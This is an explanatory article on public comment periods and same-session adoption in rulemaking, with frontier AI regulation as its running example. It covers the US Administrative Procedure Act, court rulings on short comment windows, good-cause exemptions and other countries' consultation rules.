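# Public Consultation Periods and Same-Session Adoption in Frontier AI Rulemaking

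## How a rule is made and where consultation fits

Public consultation on a rule means showing people a draft and asking for their views before the rule takes legal form. In most modern legal systems, a legislature passes broad statutes and leaves the detail to a public body, such as a ministry or a regulatory agency. Duties to consult fall mainly on these bodies. The body publishes a draft, accepts written comments from the public until a deadline, reads them and then adopts a final text. The comment window is the period between publication of the draft and the deadline.

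Governments are now writing rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and sets a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Training computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

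### Kinds of instrument

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

A public body makes binding rules under a power granted by statute. New York's RAISE Act gives this power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Any rule the office validly adopts would bind developers much as the Act itself does.

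Official guidance explains how an authority interprets the law or intends to act, without requiring anything. The United States has few clear examples for frontier AI. The closest is probably the Trump administration's framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. It is unusual because officials briefed a handful of firms on it and told them it would not be published, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

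A technical standard describes how to build or test something in enough detail for an engineer to follow. It is binding only where a law or contract requires compliance. In California, Newsom ordered a two-month expert review to detail standards for emergency shutdown of advanced models and for independent audits, Business Today reported in *Panic button*.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by companies to do something that no law requires. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to its text, the measures might one day become law.

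A release standard can take any of these forms. It is a test or condition, binding or voluntary, that a frontier model is expected to meet before its developer releases it. California's statute sets a binding standard by requiring the developer to publish a transparency report before or at release. The unpublished federal framework is voluntary.

In US federal law, the duty to consult depends on the type of instrument, not on how much is at stake. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies make rules, exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from its notice requirement (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). A pledge that companies sign is not a rule at all. A government can therefore set a release standard without a comment period, and federal policy has mostly taken this approach. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety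 Requirements* that the current administration has largely favored voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that the unpublished framework amounted to a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, firms face something close to a binding rule that only people in a few meetings could comment on.

### The stages of a rule

Notice-and-comment rulemaking, the US federal procedure for binding rules, is a convenient model because each stage is named and documented.

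Before proposing a rule, federal officials may talk informally with interested people or publish an Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, which asks for information before a draft exists. Some agencies also invite members of affected groups to negotiate a text, which may become the basis for the proposal. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes all of these steps as optional. States also consult early. For example, the Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) invited informal input from anyone, through an online form open until July 13, to help the department draft rules on automated decisions and chatbots.

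Early input can also concern general policy. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at Governor Newsom's request, and their working group accepted feedback on a draft until April 8, 2025. The group said it would incorporate responses into the final report in aggregate and not publish them individually. By contrast, formal comments on a federal rule normally go into a docket, the rulemaking's public file, where anyone can see who asked for what.

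Next the agency publishes its draft, called a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If the draft is economically or politically significant, a White House office reviews it before publication, and the agency must prepare an analysis of costs and benefits, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The notice must identify the agency's legal authority and give either the terms or substance of the rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. The Act therefore does not require the full wording, although agencies usually print it.

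Publication opens the comment window, and anyone may write in. The Office of the Federal Register gives the usual length as 30 to 60 days, with 180 days or more for some complex rules; Harvard EELP puts the usual range at 30 to 90. The section of the Act that requires comment does not specify a number of days. Agencies can extend or reopen the window, hold hearings, or add a round for replies to earlier comments. In 2026, a clause on AI purchasing went through two rounds. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, published the clause in January, revised it after initial feedback, and posted a new version on June 17 with comments open until August 3 (FedScoop, 2026), a window of 47 days.

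The agency must then consider the relevant material it has received. The Office of the Federal Register says an agency may not base a final rule on the number of comments for or against it. The agency has to reason from the whole record, which includes data and expert opinion as well as comments. In practice, it replies to comments in the preamble to the final rule, where it states the rule's basis and purpose, responds to major criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives. Comments may also persuade the agency to drop the rule. If it wants to make major changes, it may publish a supplemental draft and take comments on that. It can go straight to a final rule when the changes are a logical outgrowth of the proposal, meaning close enough to it that the public had fair notice.

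Adoption is the point at which the agency issues the final rule. Entry into force, when people must start to obey, normally comes later.

### Two intervals that people confuse

A US agency must generally publish a binding rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. For major rules the delay is 60 days, which gives Congress time to review them. This delay is easily mistaken for the comment period because both typically last 30 or 60 days, and because the Administrative Procedure Act uses the phrase "good cause" in the separate provisions that let an agency skip either.

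During the comment window, the rule is still a draft and a good objection can change it. The delay before entry into force comes after the agency has settled the text, and it gives the people bound by the rule time to prepare to comply. So a rule that takes effect 60 days after adoption may have had no consultation.

Statutes have the same kind of delay. California's frontier AI law came into force on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), 94 days after Newsom signed it. A statute's text can still change during this period, but only through new legislation. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment that became law the following March added the 10^26 threshold before the Act came into force.

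### Shortening the window and removing it

Compressed consultation means a comment window shorter than the body's usual or recommended one, or too short for the length and difficulty of the draft. These two tests can give different results. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations by three governments, describes one by Colombia's science ministry that lasted just over a week, which is short by either test. The paper also criticizes as brief a US call for comments on openly available AI models that ran for 36 days, from February 20 to March 27, 2024, although that is within the normal federal range. An Australian consultation in 2023 ran for 64 days. The US and Australian consultations asked about policy rather than a draft rule, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that whether a window seems too short depends on difficulty as well as custom. *Constitutional Law and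 AI Governance* (2025), which considers licensing of AI models, notes that complex rules may need 180 days. By that standard, an ordinary 45-day window on a licensing rule would count as compressed.

Same-session adoption means proposing and adopting a rule at the same meeting or sitting, with no interval for outside comment. The phrase is a description rather than a legal term, and no AI statute, bill or public body appears to use it. Any law that requires notice and comment nevertheless forbids the practice in effect for the rules it covers. A US agency can similarly issue an interim final rule without a prior comment period, but it usually invites comments afterwards.

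The table follows a rule from start to finish and shows what each practice takes out.

| Stage, in order of time | Full procedure | Compressed consultation | Same-session adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early contacts | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Published draft | Yes | Yes | No; the text surfaces at the sitting that adopts it |
| Comment window | Usually 30 to 60 days | Shorter than usual, or too short for the draft | None |
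| Consideration and reply | The body weighs and answers comments | The same, for whatever arrived in time | No comments to answer |
| Adoption | After the reply | After the reply | At the same sitting as the proposal |
| Delay before entry into force | Usually 30 days or more | Unaffected | Can remain in full |

Every procedure leaves room for early contact with outsiders. A body that adopts a rule in one sitting may have talked to many of them beforehand, but it chose whom to talk to, and they may never have seen the rule's wording.

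### What consultation is for

Its defenders claim that consultation gathers information, treats affected people fairly and makes officials answerable.

The argument from information is that people who build or live with a technology know things that officials do not. An exchange between two AI companies in late 2026 illustrates this, although no regulator was involved. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace themselves by common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December for the rival company Anthropic, publishing its own loss curve and listing drawbacks. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported figures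 that illustrate one of these drawbacks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 on an index of capability where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have applied to the weaker model first. An official drafting such a limit would want to know this before adopting it, while keeping in mind that Anthropic has a stake in the answer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that capture, the bending of a regulator toward the industry it oversees, is a particular concern for AI because regulators rely on expertise that regulated firms are often best placed to supply.

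Fairness is a separate argument for consultation, and it holds even when a commenter has nothing new to tell the agency. People should have a chance to speak before a rule binds them. Private briefings can supply information, but they don't give that chance to anyone who isn't invited. Practice falls well short of this ideal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that repeat players who can afford technical engagement dominate the process.

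The duty to reply to comments makes officials more accountable than the consultation period itself does. An official who must respond in print to a serious criticism cannot quietly ignore it, and a court that later reviews the rule can check it against the record. A body that adopts a rule in the same session in which it is proposed can still publish its reasons, but it has no written objections to answer.

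### The concern that rules arrive too late

The usual worry about delaying an AI rule is that it will be out of date by the time a body adopts it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules that single out powerful models by characteristics such as training compute may quickly go out of date, and they would regulate the large companies instead. Development has if anything sped up since then. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

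Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less training compute than the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that the threshold alone could miss capable models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June. Illinois enacted the 10^26 threshold in July, and New York's version does not take effect until January 2027.

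This is good evidence against fixing a number in law, but weaker evidence against comment windows. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it applies, and none of that time was spent on an agency comment window. Dropping a window of 30 to 60 days would not have kept the threshold current. The concern is stronger when an agency must keep updating a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider letting a regulator update its criteria and doubt that this would be easy. In the US federal system, amending a binding rule ordinarily requires a new draft, comment window and round of replies, so the faster models change, the more often the agency has to wait.

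## How long the window must be and what the agency owes commenters

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act governs how US federal agencies take comments, but it sets no minimum number of days. Presidents, an advisory body and judges have since suggested different minimums.

### What section 553 requires

This section of the U.S. Code requires an agency's notice to give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the proposed rule, and the rule's substance. Since July 2023, the notice must also give the web address of a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

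The agency must then give interested people "an opportunity to participate in the rule making" by submitting written data, views or arguments. It can decide whether to hear anyone in person. The final rule's statement of basis and purpose need only be "concise" and "general".

Congress meant these duties as a minimum. *How Long Is Long Enough?* (Layne, 2025), a survey of case law on comment windows, cites a 1946 House report that recommended more elaborate procedures for "matters of great import" but left it to agencies to provide them.

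Section 553 exempts some subjects altogether, including military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits and government contracts. The General Services Administration's clause on AI purchasing is a contract term, so any duty to consult on it came from procurement law rather than section 553. An agency can also skip notice and comment for good cause, such as an emergency. Anyone may petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, so outsiders can press for an update when a technical threshold is out of date, though the agency can refuse.

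### Where 30 and 60 days come from

The 60-day figure comes from Executive Order 12866 of 1993, in which President Clinton told agencies that a meaningful opportunity to comment should in most cases include at least 60 days. President Obama repeated the figure in Executive Order 13563 of 2011. These orders are instructions from a president to his own officials, and as Layne notes, they do not make 60 days a legal requirement.

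The 30-day figure has less legal authority behind it than its frequent use suggests. In 1994 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, recommended that Congress write a 30-day minimum into the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), with an exception for good cause. Congress has not done so. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided *Azar v. Allina Health Services*, a dispute over Medicare payments to hospitals. Justice Neil Gorsuch described the Medicare statute's 60-day comment period in passing as twice "the APA minimum of 30 days".

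The text contains no such minimum. Anne Joseph O'Connell and Abbe Gluck pointed this out in SCOTUSblog's *Notice and comment under the Medicare Act* the day after the decision. They thought the remark might be a tiny error or an attempt by the Court to address an unresolved argument about short windows. If it was an error, the Court had probably confused the comment period with the 30-day delay before a rule takes effect. The remark did not affect the outcome of the case, but lower courts now cite it.

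The Administrative Conference returned to the subject in 2011 with a report commissioned from the political scientist Steven Balla. *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* drew on published research, new data and interviews with rulemaking experts, and advised against requiring a minimum comment period. Members of the Conference worried that, without a minimum, agencies would give the shortest windows to the proposals likely to meet the most opposition.

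Balla (2011) returned to his earlier sample in *Brief Report on Economically Significant Rules and the Duration of Comment Periods* and found an average window of 45.1 days for economically significant proposals and 38.7 days for the rest. Nearly a quarter of the less significant proposals had fewer than 30 days, which was uncommon among the significant ones. One significant proposal, on oil spill prevention, had a two-week window, but the Environmental Protection Agency was only extending a compliance deadline that the public had already discussed. Balla warned that the sample contained few significant rules and might not represent rulemaking in general. He suggested that oversight by Congress and the White House could restrain abuse.

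His figures suggest that agencies often treated 60 days as an aspiration. Nearly 18 years after Clinton's order, the average comment period for significant rules was still about two weeks shorter than that. In June 2011 the Conference recommended at least 60 days for significant regulatory actions, but agencies remained free to ignore the recommendation.

### How courts judge a window

A court that wants to strike down a short comment window must account for *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The Atomic Energy Commission had followed section 553 in making a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear power. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the rule anyway because it thought procedures such as cross-examination would have produced a better factual record. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that agencies may add procedures, but courts generally may not demand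 more than section 553 does. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, agencies would protect themselves by holding something close to a trial over every rule.

If a judge then finds 30 days too few, it isn't obvious whether the judge is adding a procedure to the Act or interpreting the word "opportunity" in it. Layne argues that this is interpretation and therefore allowed. Most courts seem to assume the same, since they review windows without mentioning *Vermont Yankee*. But in a 2022 challenge to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a federal judge in Texas accepted 30 days as a minimum and declined to ask whether the window had been "meaningful", reasoning that this would impose the court's own policy preferences. That position is hard to defend because the 30-day minimum, unlike the flexible test, doesn't start from a word in section 553.

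Courts have mostly relied on two approaches. Some use 30 days as a baseline, so a window of that length is normally enough and a shorter one needs a special reason. Others ask whether the public had a meaningful opportunity to comment, given how complex the rule was, how urgently the agency had to act and how long it had allowed in the past. Under either approach, most courts leave the length to the agency and overturn its choice only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means the agency ignored an important part of the problem or could not give a sensible explanation.

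In 2009 the Department of Labor proposed to suspend its recent rules on temporary foreign farm workers and reinstate its 1987 rules. It allowed ten days for comment and announced that it would not consider comments on the merits of either set of rules. In 2012 the Fourth Circuit held the suspension unlawful in *North Carolina Growers' Association v. UFW*.

The court's main objection was to the ban on discussing the merits, although Layne presents this as a ruling on the length of the window. The court said the "exceedingly short" window further supported its conclusion, noting that the Department had received about 11,000 comments over 60 days on the earlier rules and only 800 over ten days on the suspension. It did not rule out ten-day windows, but it expected the cases that justified them to be rare.

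The shortcut also failed to save time. A trial court blocked the suspension in 2009, so the rules the Department had tried to suspend stayed in force. That September the Department started again with a new proposal, took comments in the ordinary way, and published a final rule in February 2010 that largely restored the old system. The second attempt took a little over five months, while a 60-day comment window the first time would have added 50 days.

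In 2020, during the pandemic, the Justice Department's immigration court agency allowed 30 days for comment on a large proposed change to immigration appeals, which included shorter deadlines for written arguments and tighter limits on reopening cases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Centro Legal de la Raza v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, Judge Susan Illston blocked the rule nationwide on March 10, 2021, holding that the challengers would probably succeed in showing that the comment period was inadequate in context. Law360 quoted her view that "30 days for a rule of this magnitude is already short".

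Much of the context was in a series of related proposals, some of which the government published after the comment window had closed. In one example from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), commenters had objected that judges would lose the power to put a case on hold while another agency decided a visa application. The immigration court agency replied that people could ask for a postponement instead, but it was separately proposing to restrict postponements. Someone commenting on the first proposal could not have known that postponements might be restricted too.

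A second federal court reached a similar conclusion about the same rule, but both decisions were preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed them because the administration changed. Layne proposes that courts build on them by considering whether an agency has issued related drafts together, how important the rule is, and how the agency's recent output compares with its past practice. The same reasoning would apply to an agency that issued separate drafts on testing, licensing and incident reporting for AI models, each with its own 30-day window.

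**Chamber of Commerce v. SEC.** In 2020 the SEC adopted conditions for firms that advise shareholders how to vote. The firms had to notify companies of their advice and pass any company response on to shareholders. The SEC later proposed, under new leadership, to withdraw those conditions. It allowed 31 days for comment over the end-of-year holidays, compared with 60 for the original proposal, and received less than a tenth as many comments.

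The Sixth Circuit upheld the SEC's comment window in *Chamber of Com. of the United States v. SEC* (2024). The majority started from the meaningful opportunity test but observed that courts usually accept 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It also held that the SEC did not have to explain departing from the White House's nonbinding 60-day recommendation. Most important, the business groups had not identified anyone who wanted to comment and couldn't, or any argument they could have made only with more time. Both sides had already assembled their arguments for the 2020 rule.

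Judge John Bush dissented. He thought 60 days was the established norm and the SEC had no emergency to justify less. Its lawyers had conceded that it was in no rush, and it spent six months considering the comments after the window closed. He also thought the groups had shown what was missing, such as data on what companies would pay to obtain the advisers' reports. Layne sides with him and calls the majority too deferential.

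The majority's demand is difficult but not impossible to meet, because people who lacked time to gather evidence may struggle to say what it would have shown. In *Centro Legal*, Courthouse News reported, the government made the same objection, that the challengers never specified what they would have said with more time. The objection failed because commenters had explained at the time what they were unable to analyze. Commenters who need more time should therefore ask for an extension while the window is open and name the missing work.

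The table sets these cases beside others that Layne, the Fourth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit discuss, in order of length.

| Days allowed | Subject | Agency's earlier or usual window | Result and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Airport landing slots | Not at issue | Upheld; delay risked widespread flight disruption |
| 10 | Farm worker rules | 60 | Struck down; agency refused comments on the merits |
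| 15 | Telecommunications | Not at issue | Upheld; Congress had ordered rapid action |
| 28 | Broadcasting and media | 90 | Struck down; officials were already circulating a draft final rule |
| 30 | Repeal of an Interior Department rule | 120 | Struck down; agency put off considering substantive comments |
| 30 | Immigration appeals | Not at issue | Blocked provisionally; related proposals obscured the rule's effect |
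| 31 | Shareholder voting advice | 60 | Upheld; challengers named no argument they had been unable to make |

Courts upheld the shortest window in the table but not several longer ones, and no agency lost on the number of days alone. Courts accepted very short windows when the hurry was real, and became suspicious of ordinary ones when the agency seemed to have made up its mind or had left out something commenters needed. This standard is flexible but not very predictable, and judges differ on whether the normal window is 30, 60 or even 90 days.

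### What gives the window force

An agency could allow 90 days for comment and still make the consultation useless by hiding its evidence or ignoring the comments. Courts have therefore read further duties into section 553.

Since the 1970s the D.C. Circuit has required agencies to disclose the technical studies and data they rely on when they propose a rule, so that commenters can test the agency's conclusions. If an agency based a frontier AI safety threshold on unpublished model evaluations, commenters would need the results to judge whether the threshold made sense, but the developer might regard those results as trade secrets.

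The legal basis for the duty to disclose is uncertain. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 2008 as a D.C. Circuit judge that the duty could not be reconciled with the text of section 553, and that the Supreme Court had rejected this kind of free interpretation in *Vermont Yankee*.

Ignoring relevant evidence can also create legal problems for an agency. In *Centro Legal*, the immigration court agency justified its rule mainly by the need for efficiency, but neither the proposal nor the final rule mentioned a year-long study of its backlog that it had commissioned from the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton. The U.S. District Court said that the agency was free to disagree with the consultants, but that its failure to mention the study raised significant questions about whether it had considered the problem properly.

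The duty to respond has firmer support. The Supreme Court has said that agencies must consider and answer significant comments, although section 553 does not use those words. An agency doesn't have to answer every letter or accept any particular suggestion. One common test, which Judge Bush quoted in the SEC case, is whether a comment can "be thought to challenge a fundamental premise" of the proposal.

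*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows what can happen when an agency misses such a comment. The Environmental Protection Agency had adopted a plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state borders, working out the required measures for 23 states together. Commenters had asked whether the same measures would still be justified if some states dropped out, and court orders in separate cases later removed about half of them. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court put the plan on hold because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, doubted that anyone had raised the point clearly enough and thought the agency's method did not depend on the number of states. A few sentences in a very large docket can therefore affect whether a court blocks a rule, which gives agencies a reason to answer comments at length and slows them down.

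An agency's reply to comments must also make sense. In *Centro Legal*, commenters warned that shorter deadlines would be unworkable while the appeals board sent documents by post. The agency replied by citing an electronic filing system due in early 2021. At the hearing that March, its lawyer told the judge that the system was not running and had "no timetable". The judge called this a quintessential example of arbitrary decision-making.

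When an agency changes its draft, the logical outgrowth test depends on whether readers of the proposal could reasonably have foreseen the change. The Supreme Court applied the test generously in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). The Labor Department had proposed to extend wage protection to home care workers employed by agencies, then decided against it. The Court found this foreseeable because a proposal is still under consideration and the agency might withdraw it. Adding a new duty without any hint of it in the proposal would be much harder to defend.

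Under this test, an agency that rewrites its draft in response to comments may have to consult again, while one that changes little can finish. Officials can reduce the risk of a second consultation by describing several options in the original notice. This works well if each option is specific enough to criticize, but a notice that leaves everything open gives commenters little to respond to.

### Reopening a rule in California

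California's rules on automated decisions illustrate this problem. The state's administrative procedure act requires 45 days for comment on a new proposal. If an agency later makes substantial changes that are sufficiently related to the original proposal, it must normally reopen comment for at least 15 days. Larger departures from the original require another 45 days.

In November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules on automated decision-making technology, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. By the time its board met on April 4, 2025, the agency had received more than 1,664 pages of written comments and heard hours of testimony, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Businesses said the rules would hurt them and hamper AI, while consumer advocates wanted strong protection from AI-related harm.

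The board narrowed the draft. Staff proposed a new definition of automated decision-making technology and dropped behavioral advertising from the requirements. Board members also told staff to shorten the list of "significant decisions" that the rules would cover. Alastair Mactaggart, a member who thought the agency was exceeding its power over privacy, warned that many parties would sue if the rules passed. Jennifer Urban, the chair, replied that such talk invited litigation. Comments, the threat of lawsuits and a national turn against AI regulation all pushed toward narrower rules, so the comments alone can't explain the change.

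Staff brought back a revised text on May 1. LaCasse reported in *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT* that it removed the term "artificial intelligence" entirely, to leave room for the legislature to write a general AI law. The text also let businesses combine notices and no longer required them to explain how they ensured the quality of the personal information their systems would process. Staff estimated that direct costs to businesses would fall by 64 percent from the April version. Urban praised the work but said the text had moved further from consumer protection than the board had asked in April.

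The board approved the text at that meeting, but only for publication. It judged the changes substantial and sufficiently related to the original, and set a comment deadline of June 2, 32 days after the vote. The window was shorter than the first one but at least twice the state minimum if the agency published the text promptly. The board adopted the rules at a later meeting on July 24, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September.

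If the board had adopted the text on May 1, people who were content with the original draft would have had the most to lose. They had little reason to defend a provision that nobody had yet removed, and reopening comment gave them a chance to do so. This delayed adoption by less than three months, from the May vote to the July vote, and the agency still finished well before its November deadline.

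### Fixed periods elsewhere

Several other legal systems, like California's, set the length of the comment period by law. The United Kingdom instead relies on a fairness standard that resembles the American test of meaningful opportunity to comment.

English courts apply the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures in London. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014. The principles apply when a body has a legal duty to consult or chooses to do so, but they do not create a general duty to consult.

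| Jurisdiction | Comment period | Where it comes from and how firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No statutory minimum; 30 or 60 days by custom | Section 553, executive orders and case law |
| European Union | 12 weeks for public consultations on major initiatives; 4 weeks for drafts of most detailed implementing rules | The Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines of 2021; internal policy with exceptions |
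| United Kingdom | No fixed number; "proportionate" and adequate time | Government Consultation Principles of 2018 and the Gunning principles; courts enforce the latter |
| Japan | At least 30 days | Administrative Procedure Act, article 39; an agency may allow less if it publishes its reasons |
| South Korea | At least 40 days; 20 for local ordinances | Administrative Procedures Act, article 43; exception for special circumstances |
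| China | Generally at least 30 days | State Council regulations on making administrative regulations and departmental rules |
| World Trade Organization | "Reasonable time"; its committee recommends at least 60 days | Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, article 2.9; exception for urgent problems |

The periods apply to different stages of rulemaking. The EU's 12 weeks usually come while the Commission is still preparing a proposal, and people may be responding to a questionnaire rather than a draft. Its four-week period is more like the American comment window and is shorter than most others in the table. South Korea's 40 days apply to a draft text.

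A fixed minimum period spares commenters some of the argument that the SEC's critics lost. Japan's minimum is 30 days, so an agency that allows only 20 without giving reasons has broken a clear rule, and nobody needs to prove what they would have written in the other ten. But the same minimum applies to a two-page amendment and to a long technical rule on testing AI models, so the agency still has to decide when to allow more time.

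The trade agreement, by contrast, gives other governments the right to comment. It covers technical regulations that may significantly affect trade and that either depart from international standards or address matters for which no such standards exist. A US agency that allowed 30 days for comment on such a rule might satisfy an American court but would give foreign governments only half the time the committee recommends.

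## Adopting a rule without a prior comment window

A US agency can adopt a binding rule without a prior comment window if it has a legal ground for doing so. The grounds differ in what the agency must show, whether people can comment afterwards and how long the rule can last.

### Good cause

Agencies most often rely on the good cause exception. An agency may use it if it finds that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and it must publish that finding in the rule with brief reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), the agency may also be exempt from duties under other statutes, such as analyzing the rule's effect on small businesses.

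"Unnecessary" covers changes of little interest to the public, such as a corrected address, and changes in which the agency has no choice. "Impracticable" and "contrary to the public interest" overlap, and agencies often cite both when they claim that delay would do harm. Courts want evidence of a specific harm. One appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration impose safety rules on helicopters in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an emergency rule on vaccinating health care staff, although officials had spent two months preparing it. Agencies that waited six to eight months have lost, because their own delay made the emergency hard to believe.

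Neither a statutory deadline nor a staff shortage is enough by itself to justify skipping public comment. The D.C. Circuit accepted the two together in *Petry v. Block* (1984) because Congress had ordered several complex rules in a short time and the office responsible had three full-time employees to write them. In 2012, the same court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) skip comment to spare a manufacturer the cost of complying. Most new rules cost somebody money, so accepting that argument would have let agencies skip comment on almost any rule.

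For frontier AI, the most relevant argument for skipping the comment window may be that advance notice causes the behavior a rule is meant to prevent. A developer that learned of a strict release standard might rush a model out before the standard took effect. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a special appeals court accepted this reasoning for price controls, because companies with advance notice of a freeze could have rushed to raise prices. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected it for new permit requirements on gas projects. The court reasoned that companies can change prices quickly but plan construction well in advance, and that the agency had no evidence they could speed it up. An AI regulator would probably have to show that developers had models close to release and could release them sooner.

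If a court rejects an agency's claim of good cause, it usually cancels the rule. The agency can argue that comments would have made no difference, but this rarely works when it took no comments, because nobody can be sure what people would have written.

### Interim and direct final rules

An agency that claims good cause can still ask for comments later. One way to do this is to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and invites comments at the same time. The agency typically promises to answer significant comments and issue a revised final version. If the agency never does, the interim rule remains in force.

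A direct final rule is meant for uncontroversial matters. The agency publishes the text with a future effective date and promises to withdraw it if anyone objects. Many agencies publish an identical proposal alongside it, so that an objection moves the text into the ordinary procedure. The Administrative Conference has made several recommendations on how to involve the public when an agency claims good cause, most recently in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024).

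The EPA popularized direct final rules in the 1980s for state air quality plans, many of which attracted no comments. By 1999 nobody had challenged one of the EPA's direct final rules in court, according to *Mississippi v. Department of Energy*, a federal appeals court opinion from the Fifth Circuit (Oldham, 2026). In 2007 Congress authorized the Energy Department to issue direct final rules for appliance standards. The department must first receive a joint recommendation from people who fairly represent the relevant points of view. It must then take comments for at least 110 days, and withdraw the rule if an adverse comment may give a reasonable basis for doing so.

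In February 2024 the department used this procedure for stoves and cooktops, a year after its ordinary proposal met heavy opposition. The comment window lasted 110 days, longer than most ordinary ones, and closed before the rule was due to take effect. Nebraska and 22 other states objected on the last day, and the department confirmed the rule anyway. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the states in August 2026. It held that the department had left opposing states out of the joint recommendation and had not considered whether the power supplies it required would wear out sooner. The court faulted the department for using a procedure designed for consensus when it knew there was none, and for then dismissing the objections.

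### State emergency rules

Unlike federal law, state law often makes emergency rules expire. In California, an agency can adopt an emergency rule only if it finds that immediate action is needed to avoid serious harm to public peace, health, safety or general welfare. It normally sends notice to people on its mailing list five working days before submitting the rule to the Office of Administrative Law. That office has ten days to review the rule, and the public can send comments during the first five. The rule lapses after 180 days unless the agency completes an ordinary rulemaking, though it may readopt the rule twice for 90 days each time.

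Texas allows an emergency rule to last 120 days, with one extension of 60 days. New York allows 90 days with renewals of 60 days, and agencies there have kept some emergency rules in force by renewing them repeatedly. Even so, a state agency must act to keep an emergency rule from expiring, while a federal interim rule stays in force if the agency does nothing. The Regulatory Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the 118th Congress, would have ended interim rules after 180 days unless the agency began the ordinary procedure. Some proposals for AI rules also include expiry dates.

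### Exempt subjects and guidance

An agency doesn't need to show urgency to skip prior comment on subjects that section 553 exempts. The exemption for military and foreign affairs functions also removes the 30-day delay before a rule takes effect. Export controls, including the 2025 rule on AI chips, are a common example, and they also have an exemption in their own statute.

The foreign affairs exemption applies only if the rule itself involves a foreign affairs function. In February 2026 the immigration court agency that had lost *Centro Legal* issued an interim rule under which many appeals against deportation would fail automatically. It relied on this exemption and on another for rules of internal procedure. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) reports that a federal court in Washington rejected both claims for the main provisions.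 It rejected the first because the government's theory of foreign affairs would have exempted almost any immigration rule, and the second because people who lose their appeals are outside the agency. The government has appealed.

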